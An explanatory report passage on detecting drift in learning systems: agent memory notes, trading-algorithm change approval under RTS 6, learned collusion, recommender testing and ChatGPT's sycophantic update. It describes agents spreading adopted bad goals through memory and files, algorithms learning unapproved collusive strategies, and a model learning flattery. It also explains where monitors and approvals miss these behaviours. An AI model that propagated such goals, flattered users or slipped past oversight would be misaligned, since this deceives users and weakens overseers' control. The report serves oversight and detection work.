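People can read stored notes, unlike weights. An operator can save a dated copy of the memory after each session or batch of tasks and list the notes the agent has added, changed or deleted. Notes that recommend a way of working deserve the closest attention, particularly if the agent wrote them after a tool failed. Each note should link to the session that produced it.

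A list of changes won't show how much each note matters. The Haversine note might have appeared as a single harmless line, but its influence grew because later tasks kept retrieving it. The operator should therefore count how often each note enters the context. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete record of updates can miss drift if the rule for selecting updates has changed. An agent that starts to save only highly rated cases may fill its memory with notes that are individually accurate but misleading together.

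When a note looks suspicious, the operator can run the same requests with and without it. If the behavior disappears without the note, the operator has found the cause and can delete the note while keeping the rest of the memory. Testing one note at a time won't work if 50 notes each contribute a little, as they might in the refund example, so removing related notes as a group can help too.

A system whose weights and notes both change needs a slightly larger test. In this hypothetical example, each figure is the share of complaints in which a support agent offers a refund the customer didn't request.

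| | March notes | June notes |
|---|---|---|
| March weights | 2% | 12% |
| June weights | 3% | 30% |

The new weights alone add 1 point and the new notes alone add 10, so an operator who tested each change separately might expect a combined rate of about 13%. The actual combined rate is 30%, because the new model relies more heavily on the notes. Testing all four combinations takes twice as many answers as comparing March with June, but it shows that neither change alone would have caused the problem.

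Reading every note soon becomes too much work for people, and automated review is unreliable. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted agents to adopt bad goals, and a later agent acted on such a goal in 71% of runs. Automated review of the agents' notes cut this to 34%, while removing the memory tool cut it to 11%.

### Restarting from a clean context

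The simplest check, which also has the best experimental support, is to restart the system without its transcript or notes, repeat the requests that caused concern, and see whether the behavior goes away. The harmful choices in *Your Agent May Misevolve* disappeared without the stored cases. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that attacks on agents succeeded much less often once researchers removed the accumulated memory.

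A restart has to be complete, which it isn't if the new session loads the old notes. Ordinary files matter too, because agents with no memory tool in Das and colleagues' study used them to pass on goals. Restoring an earlier copy of the files may not be enough either, because a rollback can keep the agent's context, as it does in *Planarian*.

Context doesn't always have a large effect. In Kaplan's trial, for example, 100 harmful examples in the prompt barely changed the model's answers on self-interest. If the behavior continues after a full restart, the likely causes are the weights, the instructions or the requests themselves, and the operator can return to comparing checkpoints.

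If a restart removes the behavior, making the restart permanent also deletes what the agent has learned about its users and their work. The behavior may also return. An agent that learned to offer refunds because customers rated them highly will receive the same ratings again, so the operator also has to change the feedback or the rule for saving notes.

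## How trading firms approve changes to their algorithms

The methods described so far mostly detect a change after it has happened. An operator can also require someone to approve each change before it takes effect. Trading firms in the European Union have to do this by law, because a faulty algorithm can disrupt a market and lose large sums within minutes.

### One change under RTS 6

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (RTS stands for regulatory technical standards). The United Kingdom kept a copy after it left the EU.

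Suppose a firm sells large blocks of shares using an algorithm that splits each block into many small orders. A machine-learning model inside the algorithm sets how fast to sell, and the firm has just retrained that model on recent data.

Before releasing the new version, the firm needs a clear method for developing and testing algorithms. Its tests must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", follows the rules of each exchange and still works when markets are under stress. The firm must run most of these tests in an environment separate from live trading. It also checks that the new version communicates correctly with each exchange's systems.

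A person chosen by senior management must authorize the release. If the change is material, a designated person must review it first, and larger changes need a deeper review. The firm then records the date and nature of the change, who made it and who approved it. It also tells the traders in charge of the algorithm, the compliance staff and the risk staff about any change in what its systems do.

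The new version starts work within preset limits on the number of securities it can trade, the number of exchanges it can use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of the positions it can build up. Separate controls check every order just before it leaves the firm and block any that are too large or too far from the expected price. Another control counts how many times a strategy has run and, at a set number, disables the system until a designated employee turns it back on.

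While the algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch it, and alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, and must be able to tell which algorithm sent each order. It also needs an automated system that searches its trading for signs of market manipulation and reports them by the next trading day.

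Once a year, the firm's risk managers validate its algorithms, strategies and approval process. This includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, check the validation report, and senior management approves it.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed ten trading firms in 2025. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, most of them understood their obligations, but the regulator found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance.

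### What counts as a strategy or a material change

RTS 6 uses the word "strategy" repeatedly without explaining where one strategy ends and another begins, so one firm might treat everything it does as a single strategy while another might claim to have thousands. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, tried to fix this in its February 2026 *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective. The strategy must produce observable trading behavior and be testable and distinguishable from other strategies.

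ESMA's definition of a strategy is close to how most researchers on drift would use the word, but it can be difficult to apply to a learning system. Suppose an algorithm meant to sell shares at low trading cost learns a new way of doing so. Its decision logic has changed, so it arguably has a new strategy under ESMA's definition. But the firm may not update its list of strategies, because the algorithm's name, code and objective are the same.

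ESMA defines a material change as any modification that could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or how well it complies with the rules. A firm must test again after a material change. ESMA also lists kinds of change that should prompt a firm to consider retesting, including retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. The word "consider" leaves some room for judgment, so a firm could decide that a particular retraining was too minor to count as material.

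ESMA tells firms to manage the risk that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change in the model's output that nobody has tested. It sets no numerical limit on accumulated change and doesn't specify the period over which to measure it. To manage this risk, a firm should at least compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not only with the version just before it.

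A system that learns from its own trades fits these rules poorly. RTS 6 requires firms to record who made each change, but no person makes the change when an algorithm updates its own weights. If any update that may alter behavior counts as material, every update needs testing, so the firm would have to freeze the model between tests. ESMA probably doesn't intend this, since it refers to minor recalibrations as a normal part of the business. It acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it specifically addresses AI.

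ESMA (2026) calls its briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", and firms that depart from it don't have to explain why. But national regulators may use it in inspections, and CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's note, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

A trading firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, so ESMA says the contract should give the firm access to the test records and let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Most customers of AI companies can't get terms this strict, and they often can't even confirm which model is in service.

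### Knight Capital's faulty release

On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it had not checked a software release. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes what happened in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

A program at Knight split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

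In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed the new code in stages from July 27, but one of them missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

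When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and losses that averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

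Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, senior staff saw positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding that limit did not stop the orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too, and incoming orders activated it.

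Knight's failure came from faulty deployment, not from a program learning from rewards, and anyone watching the firm's positions could see that something was wrong. But the case shows that an accurate change record can still mislead. A record that met RTS 6's four requirements would have listed the new code, the date, the technician and the approver. It would not have shown that one server was still running the old code. An operator therefore also has to check what is in service, for example by comparing the files on each server with the approved version. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the losses.

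The failed rollback shows that a change record should include settings as well as code. The old code was harmless only while nothing set the flag. Knight's earlier decisions to leave the old feature in place, move its counter and reuse its flag had each seemed safe at the time. A reviewer who looked only at the 2012 change might have approved it.

Once the orders began, hard limits would have helped more than better records. ESMA now expects firms to check that the small orders never add up to more than the original order, to catch this kind of loop. This check would have stopped most of the trades.

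### Algorithms that learn to collude

The rules are less likely to work when an algorithm learns a strategy that nobody approved but keeps every order within its limits. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates such a case. Its trading algorithms learned to keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or instruction to do so.

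In the main simulation, two algorithms trade a new asset in each period, such as an option about to expire. Both know what it will be worth. If they buy a lot, they push the price up toward that value and reduce their own profit. If both hold back, both earn more, but either could earn even more in the current period by placing a larger order while the other holds back. A market maker sets the price based on total orders, including random ones from *noise traders*. Other investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above.

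The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of placing order x in situation s. The situation consists of the previous price, the value of the previous asset and the value of the current one. This gives 3,100 situations, with 15 possible order sizes in each. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry in the table:

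new Q(s, x) = 0.99 × old Q(s, x) + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × highest Q in the next situation)

The algorithm usually places the order with the highest Q, but sometimes tries a random one, which it does less often as training continues. Its only information about the other algorithm is what it can infer from prices.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and continued each session until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row. They measured the result on a scale from competition to a perfect cartel:

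Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% above that level. The money came from the other investors, who lost about 108 units for every 54 that each algorithm earned.

The algorithms had learned what economists call a *price-trigger strategy*. They placed cautious orders as long as the previous price had moved only moderately. If it had moved further, which usually meant that someone had traded aggressively, both algorithms traded aggressively in the next period and earned less. Then they went back to placing cautious orders.

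To confirm this, the researchers added an unexpected outside order to a trained market. An order equal to 0.25% of an algorithm's usual order size produced no response on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all produced aggressive trading of about the same size, which is the pattern a trigger would produce. When the researchers forced one algorithm to place a larger order for one period, it gained in that period, but both algorithms lost in the next. When they trained algorithms that couldn't see the previous price, Δ fell to zero.

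With a lot of noise trading, algorithms can't infer enough about other traders' orders from prices for this strategy to work. Profits still stayed above the competitive level because of a learning error. If an algorithm tries a large order and random trades push the price against it, it records a big loss and stops placing large orders, so it never gathers the data to correct its estimate. After a lucky gain, the algorithm repeats the order and its estimate falls back toward the true value. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so both algorithms end up undervaluing them. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade aggressively in this setting, the other didn't respond.

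*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) found punishment in more modern algorithms based on neural networks. Two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset over 10 periods, and could see past prices but not each other's orders. All ten pairs learned to sell at a lower cost than competition would produce. The researchers then trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the learned selling schedule to find a profitable way to break the pattern. When they forced one of the original agents to make the new agent's first trade, the other sold faster over the next few periods, which lowered the price for both. In all 10,000 test cases, the agent that broke the pattern lost more from this response than it had gained.

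### Which controls would reveal it

Very few of the controls in RTS 6 would reveal learned collusion.

| Control | What it would probably show |
|---|---|
| Sign-off and change record | That the firm retrained the algorithm, but not what it learned |
| Testing before release | The strategy, but only if someone designed a test for it |
| Order and position limits | Nothing |
| Live monitoring for disorderly trading | Nothing, because the trading is calm |
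| Surveillance for manipulation | Possibly a pattern, but only in the firm's own orders |
| Yearly validation | Good profits, and perhaps the strategy if someone looks for it |

Order limits fail to catch collusion because colluding traders place smaller orders. In Dou and colleagues' model, if price impact is the same, each member of a two-trader cartel places orders a quarter smaller than it would under competition. Punishment can also be small. In the selling experiment, it changed the other agent's trades by roughly a tenth of a unit or less per period, when the average trade was 10 units. The kill function would end the collusion, but someone would have to detect it first.

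Reading the logs may not help much either. As Koulouris and Campajola's agents trained, trades that broke the pattern became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000, then became rarer. The extra selling that followed them also became rarer. This fits the idea that the threat of extra selling was deterring those trades, which would leave few examples of either in the logs.

A firm would therefore have to provoke the response. In its test environment, it could give a frozen copy of the algorithm two situations that are identical except for the previous price, and compare the orders. This is a policy fingerprint with two probing states. If a slightly higher previous price has no effect but a larger one makes order size jump suddenly, the firm should find out why. RTS 6 requires that algorithms not behave in unintended ways, which gives the firm a reason to run this test, but it does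 not specifically require the firm to look for this behavior.

The same test would miss collusion that comes from the learning error, because the algorithms in that case have no response for the test to provoke. But the firm is then giving up profit by trading too cautiously, so it could look for the error by checking whether larger orders would earn more. This check would be slow because of the same noise that caused the error.

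Hiding the previous price from the algorithm ended the price-trigger strategy, but such restrictions aren't a complete solution. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity could make the learning error worse.

Trading firms also have less incentive to stop unwanted behavior than Cursor had. Cursor wanted to stop Composer from avoiding risky edits because the habit made it less useful to customers. When a trading firm's algorithm learns to collude, the firm's profits rise and people outside the firm bear the losses. An exchange or regulator is better placed to detect the collusion because it can compare several firms' orders, while each firm sees only its own orders and the market's prices. Even if an exchange or regulator detects the collusion, it might not be able to act, because competition authorities usually look for communication or shared intent, and this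 kind of collusion involves neither.

### Objections to the simulations

These simulations differ a lot from real markets. Dou and colleagues' experiments took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second and 6.5 hours of trading a day, that is about 3 to more than 8,000 years. Yang (2025), in slides discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asks whether anyone really trains trading algorithms for that long, and whether there is enough data to do it while market conditions keep changing.

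Dou and colleagues point out that firms often train algorithms in simulated markets, where training can run much faster, before using them in real ones. This answers the question about time. But the algorithms Dou and colleagues studied learned by trading against each other, whereas two competing firms would normally train theirs separately. It isn't clear that algorithms trained separately would learn compatible strategies. They might if the firms used similar data or the same underlying model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the algorithms' errors could also be similar in that case.

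The newer experiment weakens the objection about training time, because Koulouris and Campajola's agents needed only 400,000 trading periods, or about 17 trading days at one per second. But prices in the experiment had almost no random movement, which makes another trader's actions much easier to detect. Koulouris and Campajola say future work should test more noise, more agents and more ways of breaking the pattern.

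Dou and colleagues varied the number of trading algorithms from two to nine and found that collusion generally weakened as more joined. Many real markets have far more than nine participants, although a few firms may dominate trading in a particular security.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding requires a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. That is a reasonable point about language and perhaps about blame, but it makes little difference to detection. The algorithms still reached a profitable pattern that nobody had programmed, and in the low-noise case they responded to departures from it in a way that made those departures costly.

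Dou and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept, which seems right. The simulations show that simple learning algorithms can find such strategies, but we can learn very little from them about how often this happens in real markets. The German petrol stations offer some evidence from a real market, but it's uncertain whether their software was learning. The possibility is enough to show operators that an algorithm can stay within every limit and still have a strategy that nobody approved.

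### What carries over to other learning systems

Operators of learning systems can adopt this record-keeping almost unchanged. They can record what changed, when, who approved it and which settings went with it, then check that the approved version is the one in service. RTS 6's requirement to trace every order to an algorithm is also worth copying. A company that runs a coding agent could store the checkpoint, prompt and memory version with each tool call. If the agent's behavior changed, the company could then see which version was responsible without reconstructing it from release dates.

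Updates to learning systems should also get independent review. ESMA says that the head of a trading desk isn't independent of the desk's traders, and the same reasoning applies to an AI team that approves its own updates. The reviewer needs the authority to refuse a release even if it improves the headline score.

Hard limits depend more on the nature of markets, because an order has a price and a quantity that a computer can check before it goes out. A misleading answer or a poor design decision in code has no similar number to check. Some actions of other systems can be measured, such as issuing refunds, spending money or deleting files. A cap on refunds would have limited the damage from the support agent that learned to offer them too freely, although the agent would still have learned to do it.

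Limits can also provide evidence of drift. ESMA recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader when an order comes close to a hard limit, and expects firms to count how often their controls trigger. If a support agent's refunds came close to the cap twice as often after an update, its operator would have good reason to compare the two versions, even if no refund had exceeded the cap.

Outside surveillance is the hardest part of trading oversight to reproduce for other learning systems. Exchanges see orders from many firms and can halt trading, and regulators can inspect a firm's records. Most operators of coding or customer-service agents have no comparable outside monitor, so a strategy that benefits the operator at someone else's expense could go unnoticed for longer.

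Human sign-off works only when material changes are infrequent enough for a person to study each one. That may be true of a trading algorithm that its firm retrains every few months, but it isn't true of a model that changes every five hours.

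## How recommender systems test and approve changes

A large recommender system, which picks the videos, posts or products each user sees, changes too often for its operator to approve each change as a trading firm would. Instead, companies mostly test a new version on some of their users and launch it if the results are good enough.

### The usual launch path

The first test normally uses old data. In *offline replay*, engineers use a log of past recommendations to estimate how users would respond to the new version. The log contains only what the old version showed, so a click has to count for more if the new version would make that recommendation more often:

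estimated click rate = average of [click × π′(a | s) / π(a | s)]

Here click is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, and π and π′ are the old and new policies. Suppose the old version shows video A 80% of the time and video B 20%, and the new version would show A 40% of the time and B 60%. In a log of 1,000 recommendations made by the old version, A got 40 clicks and B got 20. Each click on A counts as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each click on B counts as 0.6/0.2 = 3. The new version's estimated click rate is (40 × 0.5 + 20 × 3) / 1,000 = 8%, compared with 6% for the old version.

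Replay can't evaluate a video that the old version never showed, because the log has no responses to it. A new strategy may consist mainly of recommendations that the old version rarely made, so replay is least reliable for the changes an operator most needs to check. Replay also assumes that users will respond as they did when the company recorded the log.

A version that does well in replay goes to a randomized trial, or A/B test, on a small share of users. Besides the main metric, such as clicks, the company chooses *guardrail metrics*. A change that worsens a guardrail metric must not launch, even if it improves the main metric. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that every Spotify experiment has to monitor company-wide guardrails, such as app stability, and others specific to the feature under test. Rydberg attributes the 42% of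 experiments rolled back to guardrails, but the figure also seems to include changes that failed to improve their target metric. The article appears on the blog of a testing product that Spotify sells, and it doesn't say how many changes the guardrails alone stopped.

When a change fails a guardrail, teams often discuss it before deciding whether to launch it. At Airbnb, the affected teams analyze the change further, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). Rydberg suggests asking how large the regression is, whether it will last, and whether the guardrail measures something that matters to users.

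If the reviewers approve the launch, the company usually releases the new version in stages and watches for problems. Fast checks help most at the start of a trial or release. In *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe a near-real-time system that covers only the first 24 hours of an experiment, which they consider enough time to catch major issues. A day of monitoring should reveal a broken page, but not a strategy that slowly tires users.

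Every metric varies by chance, so guardrails also need some tolerance, which can let small losses pass. Rydberg gives the example of a 0.2% drop in a metric that nobody was watching. If 50 launches each caused such a drop, the metric would fall 9.5% (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.905). To measure the combined effect, a company can keep a *holdout*, a group of users who stay on an older version for months or years.

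### When two weeks of clicks mislead

Suppose a video service tests a version of its recommender that recommends more sensational videos. In a two-week trial, weekly clicks per active user rise from 10 to 11, and 98% of users in each group are still active at the end. The service launches the new version but keeps a random holdout group of users on the old one.

| Time since the start | Still active, holdout | Still active, new version | Weekly clicks per original user, holdout | Weekly clicks per original user, new version |
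|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 98% | 98% | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 3 months | 92% | 88% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 6 months | 87% | 77% | 8.7 | 8.5 |

After six months, the new version has lost 23% of its original users, compared with 13% for the holdout. It now gets fewer clicks per original user than the holdout. Clicks per *active* user are still 10% higher because that average excludes people who left, so a team tracking only that metric would miss the problem.

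Holdouts need to be fairly large. If about 90% of users stay, a holdout of 7,000 users can detect a one-point difference in retention with 80% power, provided that the group on the new version is much larger. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point requires about 700,000 users.

Long experiments have changed real decisions. When Facebook sent some users fewer notifications, they visited less at first, but the loss gradually shrank and eventually became a gain. The change would have looked like a failure in a two-week trial, but Facebook appears to have adopted it.

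### What the model learns between launches

Reviewers see the changes engineers propose, such as a new input or a different reward. But many recommenders also retrain on fresh data without anyone proposing a change, and a retrained model can raise the same metric in a new way.

Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that predicted whether a user would click on a notification and dropped those the user was unlikely to click on. The click rate rose significantly, but a large share of the notifications went to people who already used Instagram a lot, and many of them would have seen the same stories without a notification.

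Suppose active users click on 20% of notifications and inactive users on 5%, and only the inactive users' clicks lead to visits that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If each group gets 50 notifications, the click rate is 12.5% and the notifications produce 2.5 extra visits. If active users get 90 of the 100, the click rate rises to 18.5%, but the extra visits fall to 0.5. Instagram's engineers had introduced their model deliberately and noticed the pattern. If routine retraining gradually shifted a model toward sending more notifications to active users, clicks would rise in the same way, but there would be no launch to review.

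A holdout only partly solves this problem, because an old recommender is hard to preserve. Some features are easy to hold constant. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* analyzes a trial in which Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a random subset of users for at least nine years, and "no ads" meant the same thing throughout. But a recommender with frozen weights doesn't learn from responses to new videos, so it will perform worse than the live version even if the live version has learned nothing objectionable.

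The company could instead let the old version keep retraining. This keeps it current, but because it has the same objective as the live version, it may discover the same strategy. The two groups would then look alike, and the company could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. A retraining holdout therefore measures the engineers' changes well but is a poor measure of what the model learned by itself. To measure that, an operator also needs a frozen copy and has to allow for its age.

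### Trials in which both versions share data

The usual A/B test has another weakness when models keep learning. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* that both versions often train on data from all users, so each learns from the other's recommendations. They call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

A simplified version of their model shows how large it can be. Suppose version B gets 10 clicks per user per week. Version A tries more new videos and loses 1 click because some of them are bad, but the responses to those videos improve both versions' recommendations. If everyone used A, this data would add 4 clicks per user, so A would get 10 − 1 + 4 = 13. A trial with half of the users on each version produces half as much of this data.

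| Design | Clicks with A | Clicks with B | Measured advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version serves everyone (the true comparison) | 13 | 10 | +3 |
| Random users, shared data | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| Random users, separate data | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| Random countries, shared data | 12.6 | 10.4 | +2.2 |

With shared data, B benefits from A's exploration without bearing the losses that exploring causes, so the company would reject A, the better version. Training each version on separate data corrects the sign of the measured effect, but A still learns from only half as many users as it would after launch. The last row assumes that 80% of the data useful to a user comes from the user's own country, so assigning whole countries to one version removes most of the contamination. Brennan and colleagues also studied a design that divides both users and items between the versions.

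A simulation tested four algorithms with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary trial overestimated how often users followed an algorithm's recommendations by almost a factor of ten. In the main comparison, all three alternative designs reduced the bias; dividing both users and items helped most, and assigning similar users to the same version helped least. This last design also gave less precise estimates, but it avoided the new biases that come from giving each version less data or fewer items.

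Brennan and colleagues found signs of the same bias in a live recommender with millions of users. The company had boosted recently published content in some countries. People in the other countries also began to engage more with recent content, and the increase was larger where tastes overlapped more with those in the boosted countries. This fits the idea that the boosted countries' data had changed everyone's recommendations. They say the analysis isn't fully rigorous, because it compares countries before and after the change, and similar countries could have changed together for other reasons.

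A trial can miss a new strategy if the old and new versions train on shared data. If the new version learns that alarming headlines get clicks, the old version can learn the same thing from the new version's data. Both groups of users then see more alarming headlines, and the difference between them shrinks. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that running the two groups in complete isolation would avoid this interference but is often infeasible. At a minimum, an operator should keep the new version's data out of the holdout's training.

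### Raising the score by changing the users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away people whose interests are hard to predict. In the formula for separating policy from traffic, both methods raise the score by changing the traffic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift* in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

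Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision warning, for instance, is meant to change how people drive. Krueger and colleagues were concerned with cases where the designers want a learner to improve its score without causing such shifts. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, even with enough capacity and training to exploit it. A recommender trained only on the next click, for example, may never learn that today's recommendation makes next month's clicks easier to predict.

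They built two *unit tests*, tiny environments where it is easy to see whether a learner has found the unwanted incentive. One of them is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. In each round it can cooperate or defect:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

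Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The designers want an agent that considers only the current reward, so it should defect. An agent that learns to cooperate fails the test because it has found a way to gain by changing its own future circumstances.

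In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is normally zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next step. The learner fails if it makes a worse prediction now to get an easier problem later.

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The unwanted behavior appeared when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, a common way to tune a learner's settings. This method trains many learners at once and, after each interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then slightly varies the settings. The reward didn't change, and each learner still updated itself using only the current reward, but the selection step favored learners whose earlier moves had put them in a good position. Failures were more common with larger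 populations and shorter intervals.

Failures occurred even when the selection interval was a single step, so selection over a longer period wasn't the only cause. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a high reward when selection happens. Krueger and colleagues found that this correlation could also mislead a learner trained without a population. They trained five Q-learning agents to value only the current reward, and three still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Because an agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly receives 0 for cooperating and −½ for defecting, which makes cooperating look better than it is.

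They then simulated a news recommender. When the system put an article first for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. At accuracies above 60%, it caused more change than an ordinary recommender of the same accuracy. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

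A remedy called *context swapping* keeps moving learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's groundwork benefits another. It removed most of the unwanted behavior in the unit tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can't show that they do. It does show that a change in the training method can bring out a new strategy while the objective stays the same. This matters for the launch path, which somewhat resembles population-based training: companies try several candidates on live users, keep the ones that score best and build the next candidates from them. Krueger and colleagues did not test this comparison, and a launch process selects far more slowly. If the comparison holds, long trials have the drawback of giving an advantage to versions that score better by changing users over several months.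 A retention guardrail wouldn't catch a version that narrowed people's interests and kept them coming back.

### How much do live recommenders change people?

In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed estimating these shifts in users' preferences before launch. They train a model of users on past interactions, use it to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender, and compare the predicted change with one they consider safe, such as how preferences would develop without the recommender's influence. They can then penalize a recommender for shifting preferences beyond the safe change. In simulations, the penalized recommenders avoided manipulative behavior and still got engagement. However, the method depends on inferring preferences from clicks and on someone deciding which changes are acceptable. An operator could also use it to compare successive checkpoints, but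 an error in the user model would affect every comparison.

In 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described how Google measured whether the ads people saw changed how likely they were to click on later ones. Google showed two random groups different ads for a while, then treated both groups the same way. Any difference in clicking that remained had to come from changes in the users. People who had seen more or worse ads had become less likely to click on any ad. Studies of this kind led Google to halve the number of search ads it showed on mobile devices. The operator of a recommender system could use the same method to find out whether several months on a new version have changed what people click on.

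Evidence of deeper change is weaker. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarization didn't change significantly. The study could have missed slower effects, and it didn't measure changes in taste. The evidence from live systems suggests that they change people's habits, but none of it shows that a commercial recommender has learned to change its users because doing so raised its score.

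### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a launch process can fail when a model learns partly from its users' approval. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of training signals can make training favor flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and user feedback scores it 2 points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and feedback has 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4 relative to the frank one. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it scores +0.2, and training begins to favor it.

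The update did well on most of the checks a recommender would go through. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users with harmful requests. A small user trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

That trial was probably the wrong test for this problem, because the ratings that measured success came from the same kind of feedback that had just been added to the reward. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, a trial that measures approval will make the flattery look like an improvement.

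Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but the expert testers who felt uneasy about the update had not been specifically told to look for it, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore gave their vague impression less weight than the favorable numbers. The rollout took only two days, which left little time for a staged release to reveal the problem. By the end of the weekend, OpenAI had changed the system prompt as a quick fix, and the full rollback took about another day.

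OpenAI's new approval process treats behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, and staff can block one based on human judgment even if the A/B results look good. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned an optional early-access phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. The power to block a launch is probably the most useful of these measures against a new strategy, because an experienced tester may notice a habit that no one has named yet and that a sycophancy test isn't designed to find.

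### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the process described so far, the company decides for itself what to test. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) imposes some outside duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks from their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include threats to elections, fundamental rights, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires effective measures to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires an independent audit every year.

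These rules don't fit a continually retrained recommender well. Retraining an existing feed doesn't obviously count as deploying a new functionality, and there is no settled threshold for a critical impact, so a platform could reasonably conclude that routine retraining never triggers an early assessment. The yearly assessment still has to cover how the recommender works, but a new strategy could operate for up to a year before the next one. ESMA's guidance for trading firms is more specific and lists retraining as a reason to consider new tests.

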